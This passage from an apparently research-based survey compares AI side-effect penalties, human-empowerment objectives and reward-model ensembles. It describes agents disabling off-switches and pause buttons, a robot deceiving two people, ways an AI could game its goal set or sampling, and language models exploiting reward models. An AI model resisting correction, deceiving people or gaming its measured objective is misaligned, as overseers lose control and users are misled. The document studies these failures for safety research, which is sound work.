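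1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collect images of the game.
2. They train an autoencoder on the images. Its first half, the encoder, compresses an image to a single number, and its second half tries to rebuild the image from that number.
3. The encoder's output becomes the auxiliary reward. If the encoder produces several numbers, the researchers add them up using random weights between 0 and 1.
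4. For a million steps, the agent trains to maximise the auxiliary reward. This produces a Q-function, which the researchers then freeze.
5. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the task reward minus the AUP penalty for this one auxiliary reward. The weight λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent learns the task before the penalty becomes severe.

At the default setting, the encoder learns to compress each image into the single number most useful for rebuilding it, and that number is the reward. The paper calls this reward "randomly generated", but the randomness comes from exploration and training, not from random weights. An early version in *Attainable Utility Preservation* was more random because it compressed each image to 16 numbers and combined them with random weights.

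The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. It uses the earth mover's distance, the least total effort needed to rearrange one pattern into the other. In Wainwright and Eckersley's version, moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, moving it five squares as about 0.76, and creating or deleting one as 1. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

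### What one learned reward achieved

The researchers compared AUP with PPO and DQN, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms run without a penalty. A fourth agent, "Naive", was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value. A fifth used AUP with no encoder and a random projection, which is a random weighted sum over a shrunken image. For each task, they generated four sets of eight levels and trained 18 AUP agents in total, with three to five random seeds per set.

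| Task | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Higher | 28% | Side effects about the same as DQN's |
| prune-still-easy | About the same | About 75% | No better than PPO |
| append-still | Lower | 63% | Slightly worse than AUP |
| append-spawn | 111% | 39% | 52% of PPO's side effects, with AUP's reward |

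The researchers tuned their settings only on append-still-easy and reused them on the other tasks, so tuning on append-spawn doesn't explain the reduction there. Turner later listed as an open question why AUP did so much better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which looks like the simpler task.

Naive caused fewer side effects than AUP on append-still and prune-still-easy, but earned less reward. Nothing moves on its own in these tasks, so penalising changed cells is nearly the same as penalising the side-effect score. On append-spawn, where cells constantly change on their own, Naive wandered about and usually earned no reward. AUP also has an advantage when changes are reversible, such as when the agent moves a crate that it can put back. With the study's γ of 0.97 and rewards between 0 and 1, a change that the agent can undo in two steps alters the optimal value of any goal by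 at most 1.97, where the maximum possible value is 33.3.

The results seem to favour the learned encoder reward over the random projection, but the two agents may have faced penalties of different strengths. The paper lists λ as 0.001 for the projection, while λ for the encoder reward rises to 0.1. Because the two rewards are also in different units, these figures don't show which penalty was stronger. The projection may have done worse because it was a poor goal to preserve, or because its penalty was too weak. Scaling both rewards to the same typical size and testing them over a range of λ would distinguish between these explanations.

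### Varying the encoder and the number of rewards

On append-still-easy, Turner and colleagues also tried encoders that produced 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. Larger encoders usually led to more side effects. Agents had more trouble learning the rewards from larger encoders, which presumably left them with inaccurate Q-functions. A reviewer pointed out that this makes it impossible to tell whether a richer set of features is worse in itself or only harder to learn from. They also varied how many levels the agent trained on. Even when every episode took place in a new level, an encoder that produced 16 numbers showed the potential to reduce side effects substantially without lowering the reward.

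They then tried one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards. More rewards did no better, and four or eight did worse, which surprised them because adding rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. But this test kept the encoder at its default size of one number. By the paper's description, the auxiliary reward at that size is the encoder's output, so the agent would have had up to eight separately trained Q-functions for the same goal. Applying the researchers' random weights would not have made the goals different, because multiplying a single number by a positive weight only changes its scale. The test therefore gives no evidence about whether a larger sample of different goals helps in SafeLife.

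Later student work at Oregon State University did use different goals. Saxena and Crowley trained agents to cross SafeLife levels, taking auxiliary rewards from neural networks with fixed random weights (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments*, undated slides). Their lowest side-effect score was 5.165 without a penalty, and 2.861, 2.806, 2 and 2 with one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards. The trend fits the gridworld results, but these are the best scores for each setting, not averages, and the improvement from one reward to eight is smaller than the amount that disturbing one typical pattern adds to the score. Agents using a second design, which predicted the penalty directly, mostly ran out of time before reaching the goal.

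A larger test than the SafeLife sweep is feasible. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (2023) used 4, 16, 64 and 256 random-network rewards in 15 Atari games to help agents learn better internal representations. It did not study safety, but testing the same numbers of rewards and scoring the agents on held-out goals would answer the question that the SafeLife sweep left open.

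The sweep also shows how much the results depend on the choice of levels and scoring method. In the sweep, AUP with its default settings caused just over half the side effects that PPO did, compared with 28% on the same task in the main experiment. When the researchers raised the final λ to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether.

### The reviewers' objections

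When the SafeLife paper by Turner and colleagues was reviewed for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, one of the five reviewers asked whether the task reward would work as the auxiliary reward. The researchers tried it and got about as many side effects as with plain PPO, because changes in how much task reward the agent could earn didn't track damage to green cells. A single auxiliary reward can therefore fail completely, so the encoder's reward must have had some property that the task reward lacked.

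The same reviewer wondered whether longer training would let the agent "overfit" the single auxiliary reward and cause more damage. The researchers extended training from 5 million to 15 million steps with three seeds. Side effects fell by 24% on append-still-easy, 53% on append-still and 12% on prune-still-easy, but rose by 17% on append-spawn. The rise is worth following up, though three seeds are too few to distinguish it from chance when results varied so much between sets of levels.

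Reviewers also asked for comparisons with relative reachability and with uniformly random rewards. The researchers answered that neither was feasible with billions of states, and that another team had failed to train reachability-preserving agents even on append-still-easy. One reviewer found the practical meaning of the side-effect score unclear and said the results of different methods overlapped a good deal. The researchers replied that halving the score means disturbing roughly half as many green cells, which doesn't address the overlap.

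Two reviewers thought Turner and colleagues' paper lacked novelty because it applied an existing method to an existing game. The researchers replied that nobody had shown a side-effect penalty working in any environment this complex, and the meta-reviewer agreed that the results were significant and new. The meta-reviewer was less satisfied with the theory, which was cut to one proposition in an appendix in the published version.

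Another objection was that realistic environments may not have an obvious no-op, or way to do nothing, and that doing nothing is not always safe. In Wainwright and Eckersley's example, an agent driving a car might conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel. For cases like this, Turner says the designer should choose a more suitable inaction policy, which presumably means something like pulling over. That is easy enough to specify for a car, but it requires the designer to know what safe inaction looks like in each new setting.

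### Why one reward may have been enough

Different standards explain part of the puzzle. In Options, the agent either wedges the crate or doesn't, and Turner's figure of more than five rewards is for consistently avoiding this. In SafeLife, one reward left between 28% and 75% of the damage. An Options agent that still wedged the crate in 28% of trials would not count as consistent.

A single auxiliary reward still prevented a lot of damage. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the optimal value of a wide range of goals, so the loss can be detected using almost any one of those goals. The task reward's failure shows that "almost any" is too strong. At least three explanations fit the results, and they have different implications for a more capable agent.

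The encoder may have captured most of what the side-effect score measures. Green patterns take up a visible part of the screen, so leaving them out would increase the encoder's error when it reconstructs the screen. If this explains the result, the method's success depends on the damage being conspicuous. An encoder trained the same way could omit a small but important detail, such as one person in a crowd, with little effect on its error. Researchers could test this explanation by hiding the green cells from the encoder, leaving them in the game, and training the agent as before. If the agent then destroyed as many green patterns as PPO, the protection must have come from the encoder's features, but if it still avoided them, something else was responsible.

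Alternatively, the learned Q-function may respond to almost any change, even one irrelevant to the auxiliary goal. The network was trained on a million steps of play and then kept fixed, so its estimates may have been poor in the new situations the agent later reached. The penalty would then discourage unusual actions in general. AUP's longer episodes on append-still, at about 780 steps compared with 472 for PPO, fit this explanation. The results on append-spawn fit it less well, because AUP's episodes were a third shorter than PPO's and its reward was higher.

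Researchers could test this without training a new agent to do the task. They could save a few thousand game states, make changes of equal size to each (destroying a green pattern, moving a crate and moving it back, adding a grey cell), and record how much the Q-function's output shifts. They could then repeat the measurement with a Q-function trained on the same images with the rewards shuffled among them. If its output shifted just as much, the content of the sampled goal would hardly matter.

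Third, the agents may have been too weak to find harm that the penalty missed. In the model of 100 adjustable features, only an agent with fine control could easily find shifts that incurred no penalty. A SafeLife agent can affect only nearby cells, one at a time. It also has no reason to look for unpenalised damage, because destroying green cells earns it nothing. The longer training runs don't settle whether the agents were too weak, because they gave the agent more practice but still no reward for such damage.

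To test this, researchers could reward the agent for destroying green patterns, keep the AUP penalty in place, and vary the training time and the number of auxiliary rewards. If the agent learned to destroy patterns at almost no penalty with one auxiliary reward but not with 64, this would show that a small sample had protected the patterns only because the agent had no incentive to get around it. If the agent couldn't learn to do this even with one auxiliary reward and ten times the training, the correlation between goals would look much more robust than the 100-feature model implies. Testing on held-out goals would show whether the agent had moved the harm somewhere else.

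*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a related idea to language models, replacing AUP's Q-functions with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. The system chooses among the agent's proposed actions by subtracting the overseers' penalty, and it raises λ after each observed harmful outcome. This gives a guarantee on the rate of observed harm, but unobserved harm never raises λ. In a modified version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to act against them. Somebody chose these overseers for the job, so the experiment provides little evidence about random goals.

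### Avoiding side effects and accepting correction

Neither study includes a person pursuing a goal that the agent could obstruct. In Damage, the person is an obstacle that paces along a row and disappears if the agent bumps into it, and SafeLife has no people. The results therefore concern what the agent itself can still do.

Of the nine tasks, only Correction involves an off-switch, and the plain version of AUP failed it because it looks only one step ahead. For example, an auxiliary reward might give 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step is worth 249 because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The measured change is only 1, although disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on forever or shuts down.

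The planning version fixed this by using longer forecasts, like those proposed for the subagent problem. It forecasts that doing nothing will end in shutdown, where every auxiliary value is 0, so the full 250 counts as a change. The fix needs a model of the environment good enough to predict the shutdown, which the planning agents had but the SafeLife agents did not.

It also depends on penalising gains, since the losses-only version disabled the switch even with planning. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* combines a losses-only penalty with a one-step comparison, and both choices failed in Correction. The method's other components might make up for this.

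Accepting shutdown in Correction is easier than accepting correction from a person who can be misled, because the switch operates automatically after two steps and the agent can't talk anyone out of using it. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner says that AUP agents generally accept being switched off but may still manipulate people when doing so doesn't increase their power. He also expects AUP to have trouble with effects far from the agent, because they may not change its auxiliary values. An agent that persuaded its operator to leave the switch alone for some unrelated reason could combine both problems, and neither the gridworlds nor SafeLife would reveal this.

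## Experiments that measure the human's own ability to reach goals

The AUP experiments could leave people out because AUP measures only what the agent can do. An experiment that measures the human's ability needs a model of how she would pursue each goal she might have. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham described an algorithm that learns such a model and then trains a robot to increase her individual power.

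In the first phase, the algorithm learns the human policy function. A simulated human practises each possible goal separately, and the algorithm estimates how good each action is for that goal. She then acts partly out of habit and otherwise picks actions at random, favouring the better ones. She knows the robot's commitments but expects the worst of anything they leave open.

Heitzig and Potham chose this pessimism to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. Suppose a human may want task A or task B, and has two buttons. With a reliability exponent ζ of 2 and no discounting, her power depends on what the robot does:

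| The robot | Chance of getting the task she wants | Sum over both goals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does task A at once | 1 for A, 0 for B | 1 | 0 bits |
| Responds to the buttons without explaining them | ½ for each | ½ | −1 bit |
| Commits to doing A for one button and B for the other | Nearly 1 for each, if she is rational | Nearly 2 | Nearly 1 bit |

The robot does best by explaining its buttons to the human, even though it never guesses which task she wants. But the designers shaped the human model to produce good incentives, so the scores don't predict what real people would achieve.

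In the second phase, the algorithm holds the human's behaviour fixed. It learns the probability C that she reaches each goal given what the robot does, the sum of C^ζ over all goals, and the robot's policy together. Every few steps, it draws a new goal at random for her to pursue. If there are K possible goals, the algorithm estimates the sum as K × C^ζ, using the value of C for the drawn goal. This estimate is correct on average over many draws.

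### Why the algorithm must learn the sum before inverting it

With one human and the simplest parameter values, the robot's reward is −1/X rather than the sum X itself. Inverting the sum protects people who have little power. Reducing a person's attainable goals from two to one lowers the robot's reward by 0.5, while reducing them from 100 to 99 lowers it by about 0.0001.

Suppose the human can attain exactly one of ten goals, so X is 1. The estimate of X from a single sampled goal is 10 if the human can attain that goal and 0 otherwise. These estimates correctly average 1, but their inverses are 0.1 in the first case and infinite in the second, so the average inverse is infinite. Heitzig and Potham mention adding a small constant to X to keep such formulas defined. With a constant of 0.1, the average inverse is about 9, while the correct value with the same constant is 0.91.

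The problem is milder, but still present, when every goal is within reach. If the human is certain to attain five of the ten goals and has an even chance at each of the others, X is 6.25 and its inverse is 0.16. Estimates of X from a single sampled goal are either 10 or 2.5, and their inverses average 0.25.

The algorithm keeps a running estimate of X for each state, moves it slightly towards each new draw, and inverts only the estimate. AUP doesn't need a running estimate because its penalty is a plain average over goals, so sampling one new goal per step gives the correct expected penalty.

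A precise estimate can take many draws. If the human is certain to attain one goal in ten and can't attain the rest, about 3,600 draws bring the standard error down to 5% of X. If she can attain only one in a thousand, it takes about 400,000. The second case is probably closer to real life, because people can't attain most of the things they could conceivably want. A neural network can apply what it learns about one state to similar states, which would reduce the number of draws, but two states may look alike and still differ in whether she can attain the one goal that matters.

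Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge reliably. They are less sure about the second, because the robot's policy and the human's chances of reaching goals keep changing each other. When there are too many goals to learn separately, they suggest training a single network that takes the goal as an input, using sampled goals. The network could then model the human's behaviour poorly for goals that are rarely sampled. They also describe a neural-network version that adds up the human's chances for every goal in each new state instead of estimating the sum from a sample. This removes the sampling error, but the amount of computation grows with the number of goals.

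### The key and the door

Heitzig and Potham tested the two-phase method in a small gridworld. A locked door separates the human from a green square that she wants to reach, and only the robot can open it. The robot has no information about the green square. Its reward depends only on her power, and every open cell counts as a possible goal.

In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then stepped aside to let the human through. It was not rewarded for these steps individually. It learned them because giving the human access to unreachable cells raised her power the most, and standing in the doorway would have blocked that access.

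The result shows that a robot can learn several steps of useful help without knowing the goal. It is weak evidence about sparse sampling, because the goal set contained every cell. The task would also have been easy for a small sample. If half the cells lay behind the door, five random goals would all miss them only about 3% of the time. But if the door hid only a cupboard, one cell out of 20, five random goals would miss it 77% of the time. A harder test would train the robot on a few cells and also reward it for storing crates, then check whether it blocked the cells outside the sample.

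### When the robot would disable its pause button

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham also work out when a robot would disable its pause and destroy buttons. The human can attain y goals with the robot's help and only x without it. Each working button adds one goal she can attain, because she might want to pause or destroy the robot.

In one worked case, y is 100, and the robot expects the human to press each working button with 1% probability per step. It disables both buttons only if x is about 1 or less, meaning she can do almost nothing without it. For larger x, it leaves the pause button working but always disables the destroy button. If the chance of her destroying it falls to 0.1%, it leaves the destroy button working too, but only if x is above about 92, so that losing the robot would barely reduce her power.

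This analysis counts pausing the robot as one goal among 101. Suppose a designer instead trained the robot on a fixed sample of 30 goals, drawn independently from that set. The sample would leave out pausing about 74% of the time. A working pause button would then add nothing to the measured sum but would still put the robot's help at risk, so the robot would do best to disable it. The human would lose the ability to correct the robot, but this loss would not lower the measured sum. Drawing new samples during training would give pausing its proper weight, provided the full goal set included it.

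Another of Heitzig and Potham's examples shows a harm that goes undetected even with the full goal set. Two people each have one goal and can cooperate or defect. Each succeeds with probability ¾ if both cooperate and ⅙ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the other has a ⅓ chance. The robot can decide what each believes about the other. With correct beliefs, one defects and the other cooperates. If the robot falsely convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate, because ⅓ is better than ⅙.

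When ζ is 2, the robot compares the sums of the inverses and chooses the outcome with the lower sum. The sum is 1 + 9 = 10 for the honest outcome and about 3.6 for the dishonest one, so the robot deceives both people. The framework treats different beliefs as different states, so a goal set could include knowing the truth, but neither person's does. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a separate penalty for false beliefs about how others will behave.

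### Empowerment as a way to avoid listing goals

Empowerment measures only how much a person's actions can influence what happens next, so it requires neither a set of goals nor a model of how the person would pursue each one. Researchers usually approximate it because it is hard to compute exactly.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Their method, Empower, prepares the training data as follows:

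1. It takes a finished program and cuts it off at a random point.
2. A language model calculates how likely the next stretch of the program is, given the text so far.
3. The method keeps the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. The assistant trains to write that stretch and then stop.

The reasoning is that predictable text gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant may as well write it. When the text becomes hard to predict, she probably has a decision to make. The information that her next piece of text carries about the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about that piece, so predictable text has low empowerment. But unpredictable text can have low empowerment too. An arbitrary variable name is hard to predict and hardly affects the program, yet the assistant would leave it to her, as it would the choice of algorithm.

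The training data came from 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by Gemma 3, a language model from Google. Gemma also played the programmer in the simulated tests, which used 554 problems. It solved more of them with Empower than with any of the alternatives, including assistants trained to write suggestions of fixed or random length. For one small assistant model, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of problems solved with Empower was more than double that of the strongest alternative.

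Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try two assistants without knowing which was which. The baseline assistant was the same Llama model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion.

| | Empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
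| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using Empower more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Because Empower made fewer and shorter suggestions, the user study can't show how much of the benefit came from its stopping rule and how much from interrupting people less. The simulated comparison with other trained assistants is better evidence for the rule.

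Neither test covered a range of goals. Each participant was given a set problem with test cases and could reject any suggestion. The experiments show that an objective inspired by empowerment can produce a helpful assistant, but not that it would stop a capable agent from taking options away from people.

Experiments have not yet measured individual power at this scale. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham left scalable ways of estimating it to a follow-up paper and called for tests in large environments with real people.

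### How individual power and empowerment are related

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two measures through a third. Goal revelation is the number of bits an observer learns, on average, about a person's goal by watching what happens. If she is equally likely to have any of N goals, it can be at most log₂ N. They prove that

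floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information passed on by her actions ≤ empowerment

For the first step, suppose no course of events satisfies more than one goal, and the observer guesses that the person wanted whatever she got. If she usually gets what she wants, the guess is usually right, so events must carry information about her goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the rate of correct guesses into a minimum number of bits. This minimum rises with individual power, and is 0.53 bits for two equally likely goals and a 90% success rate.

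The second step holds because her goal can affect the world only through her actions. The last step holds because empowerment is a maximum over every possible way of acting, and hers is one of them.

High individual power therefore guarantees a certain amount of revelation and empowerment, but both can be high even when individual power is low. In a small world constructed to show this, the human has four possible goals and three time steps. One robot policy blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven switches unrelated to them. The other freezes the switches and lets her reach any of the goals.

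| | Switches respond | Goals respond |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable sequences of events | 8³ = 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goals she can attain | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With the switches, the human can flip one of seven or do nothing at each step, which gives her eight choices per step. With the goals, she can reach one of four at any of three steps, or reach none. A robot that maximised her empowerment would choose the switches, and adding switches or time would strengthen that preference.

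Sampling even one of the four goals would be enough to reject the first policy, because it blocks all four. A sample that small does better here than a measure that uses no goals. But suppose a fifth person wants all the switches turned on. The second policy makes that impossible, yet a measure based on the original four goals would show no loss.

Making every state a goal would include the fifth person but bring back the first problem. The human can produce 64 arrangements of the switches in three steps, including the starting one. With goals responding, she can end up in only five states. Without discounting, her individual power would be 6 bits with the switches and 2.32 bits with the goals, so this measure would also favour the switches. Individual power gives the right answer here only if someone first decides which states are worth wanting.

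A measure of one human's empowerment can also fail to detect harm to other people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one human's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27–56% of randomly generated environments.

### The scrambled interface

A second counterexample shows that a person can reveal a goal without being able to attain it. Suppose an interface with two options delivers the chosen outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing. If someone swaps the outcomes behind the two options, an observer who knows about the swap can still tell what the person wanted, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person's chance of getting what they wanted drops from 90% to zero.

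Individual power detects the swap because it measures whether she reached the goal she was pursuing. As with the swapped button labels in the donuts-and-dogs game, this depends on the human model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that she keeps choosing as before. If they modeled her as an ideal planner who knew about the swap, the measure would show no loss.

They derive a second lower bound on goal revelation that allows goals to overlap and uses only records of past interactions. It compares how often people achieve their goals with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose there are ten possible goals, people achieve their own 80% of the time, and the average interaction satisfies two goals. The chance rate is then 20%, and the lower bound is 1.2 bits. An operator who saw this figure fall over several months would have a warning that users might be losing influence.

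If users never got what they wanted but the system still satisfied two other goals each time, the figure's floor would be 0.32 bits rather than zero. Calculating the figure requires a record of what each user was trying to do, and it covers only the goals on the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise using it to monitor a system, not to train one, because training on it would corrupt the figure.

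### Fifty thousand random states

To see how the measures behave in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state, the human chooses among eight actions, each of which leads to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. All five outcomes count as goals, and she picks the action most likely to produce the one she wants.

The chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits, and the floor set by individual power 0.274 bits. The measures tended to rise and fall together, but the best of an environment's 50 states often differed between measures. Empowerment and goal revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did in 41.8%. The floor ranks these states in the same order as individual power, so the 41.8% figure also applies to goal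 revelation and individual power.

The disagreements were mostly small. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. However, agreement fell as the researchers added actions and outcomes. The simulation also left out both problems from the counterexamples, since every outcome was a goal and nobody scrambled the interface. It set ζ to 1, where individual power does not reward reliability.

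The simulation did not sample goals. The researchers released their code, and a small change to it would measure the sampling gap directly. The modified code would drop one or more of the five outcomes from the goal set, choose the best state for the remaining outcomes, and record how much the human's chances of reaching the dropped outcomes fall.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out the derivations and wrote the code. They also report using fresh instances of Claude, along with Google's Gemini, to look for errors. Readers can check the switch and interface examples by hand, so independent review would be more useful for the general proofs.

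### Goal sets from language models

The goal set has to include what people might want and leave out arrangements of meaningless switches. Heitzig and Potham expect that designers could derive such a set from a language model's internal representations of world states and human goals, but they haven't tested this. The model has learned statistically what people tend to want, so designers wouldn't need data about any particular person.

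A language model could also generate goals for an auditor to sample. If the auditor prompts it separately for each goal, with the same instructions, the answers are independent draws from the same distribution, so the earlier limits on the harmed share apply to the goals the model would produce. Those limits wouldn't be justified for a long list generated from a single request, because each goal would depend on the ones before it. Neither method gives much information about goals the model seldom produces, such as those of a small religious community or wishes that nobody has yet put into words.

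Individual power counts every goal equally, so the list also determines how much weight each kind of goal gets. In the button analysis, a list with ten separate reasons for pausing the robot would give the robot a stronger incentive to keep the pause button working than a list with one. Whoever writes the list, or trains the model that generates it, therefore influences how readily the robot accepts correction.

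Heitzig and Potham instead consider weighting goals openly, either by giving plausible goals more weight (2025) or by using a probability distribution over goals that the AI updates as it learns about people (2026). Either change gives up the axiom that all goals count equally. The second also gives the AI beliefs about what people want, which their original design avoided. They criticise an alternative approach to AI ethics partly because it needs a list of fundamental human capabilities, which is difficult to compile, but a goal set that leaves anything out presents much the same difficulty.

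None of these papers settles who should choose the goals. The pause button example suggests that, at a minimum, the people responsible for the system should manually add goals about correcting it, because random sampling may miss them and a language model may rarely mention them.

### How an AI could game its goal set

The choice of goals affects how well an AI that maximises individual power scores on its objective. Heitzig and Potham warn that a faulty training process could produce "convenient" goal sets and world models, leading to wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising such an objective can game the choice of goals, and they announce a companion manuscript on this failure and an architectural fix.

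Under the formula for individual power, a human who is certain to attain four of ten goals if she tries, and can't attain the other six, has 2 bits of power. If the AI can add 16 goals that are already satisfied, such as the room having a floor, the sum of her success probabilities rises from 4 to 20 and her measured power rises to 4.32 bits, although nothing has changed for her. Deleting the six goals she can't attain wouldn't affect the sum, but it would raise any measure that averaged over goals.

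The AI could also distort the measure by influencing which goals are sampled. The 2025 algorithm multiplies each draw by the number of goals, which gives the right answer only if every goal is equally likely to be drawn. If the human can attain one of ten goals and the AI arranges for that goal to be drawn half the time, the estimated sum averages 5 instead of 1. Someone inspecting the goal set would see no change.

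Designers can keep the list of goals and the random draws from it out of the AI's reach. A list that they update from what people say they want is harder to protect, because the AI can influence people. The AI could raise people's measured power by persuading them to want things that are easy to get. Fixing the list before deployment would remove that incentive, but the list would then miss any goals people developed afterwards.

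## Indirect evidence from training language models against several reward models

A language model in training has an incentive to exploit mistakes in its reward, whereas the SafeLife agents had no incentive to look for damage that their auxiliary reward missed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then trains to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model that is accurate on average can still be a poor training target, because optimisation concentrates on responses that it scores much too highly. With enough training, the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the responses falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

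A common defence against reward hacking is to train against an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they won't all overrate the same response. If training still produces responses that all of them overrate, then a handful of learned rewards has failed to constrain a strong optimiser. The worry about sampled goals is that they would fail in the same way.

The comparison is loose because reward models score responses, not a human's ability to reach goals. The members of an ensemble also all estimate one set of preferences, whereas sampled goals are supposed to span many. If two reward models give the same response different scores, at least one of them is wrong, but two sampled goals can rate an outcome differently without either being wrong, because different people could hold them.

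### Five reward models from one base

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built ensembles of five reward models. All five started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores:

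- the mean
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the five scores
- the variance penalty, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose four reward models give a bad response a score of 2 and the fifth gives it −3. In a second case, the fifth makes the same mistake as the others. With λ at 0.5, the three rules give:

| Scores | Mean | Variance penalty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
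| 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula, −β log(average of e^(−R/β)), where R is a member's score and a lower β means more pessimism. The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case as β shrinks. The first two terms of its expansion are the mean minus variance/(2β). Choosing a rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give disagreement. If all the members agree, the formula returns their shared score, whatever β is.

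Coste and colleagues measured true quality with a much larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, which also labelled the training comparisons. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

They first tested best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, they saw no over-optimisation when using the worst case or the variance penalty, but they did see it with the mean when the labels were noisy. For their main 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

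Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Taking the worst case or penalising variance reduced it, but eliminated it only in combination with a KL penalty, which penalises the language model for drifting away from its original behaviour. With these methods, a small KL penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality. Four reward models did noticeably better than three, but a fifth usually added little.

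### Why a shared base produces shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. This let them compare five reward models that shared a pretrained base with five that each had a different one.

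All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. For summaries, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The preference data therefore did little to determine how a reward model should score responses unlike those in its training data. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning mostly determines which of the base model's existing features are rewarded. Changing the fine-tuning seed leaves those features largely the same, so reward models from the same pretraining run score unfamiliar responses similarly. A new pretraining run produces somewhat different features, and therefore different scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also traces biases in reward models to pretraining.

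The effect was large. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Other reward models with the same base scored them 2.63, and those with different bases scored them 2.35. The first model therefore overrated its picks by 0.53 compared with the models with different bases, and comparison with the same-base models revealed only 0.25 of that.

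Ensembles also performed better when their reward models were built on separate base models. In the table below, the win rate is how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the language model before optimisation. A single 3-billion-parameter reward model achieved a win rate of 85.3%.

| Rule | Five members, same base | Five members, different bases |
|---|---|---|
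| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Worst case | 86.8% | 88.3% |

On this task, the worst case did slightly worse than the mean, except with the smallest reward models, where it did slightly better. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance matters more for the smallest models. This may also explain why cautious rules did so well for Coste and colleagues, who used small reward models and noisy labels.

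Using reward models with different bases didn't stop over-optimisation under reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models and the summary task, reducing the KL penalty's weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the quality score from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for the mean of five with different bases. These scores come from an evaluator trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that hadn't seen that data, showed more over-optimisation, so the first evaluator probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

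Some of the shared errors were easy to see. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against five reward models with different base models, the assistant answered with a list about half the time. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and less specific when it was for factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. The reward models still shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and a set of human comparisons.

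Disagreement between the reward models is least useful as a warning in such cases. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can lead the language model to produce responses for which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

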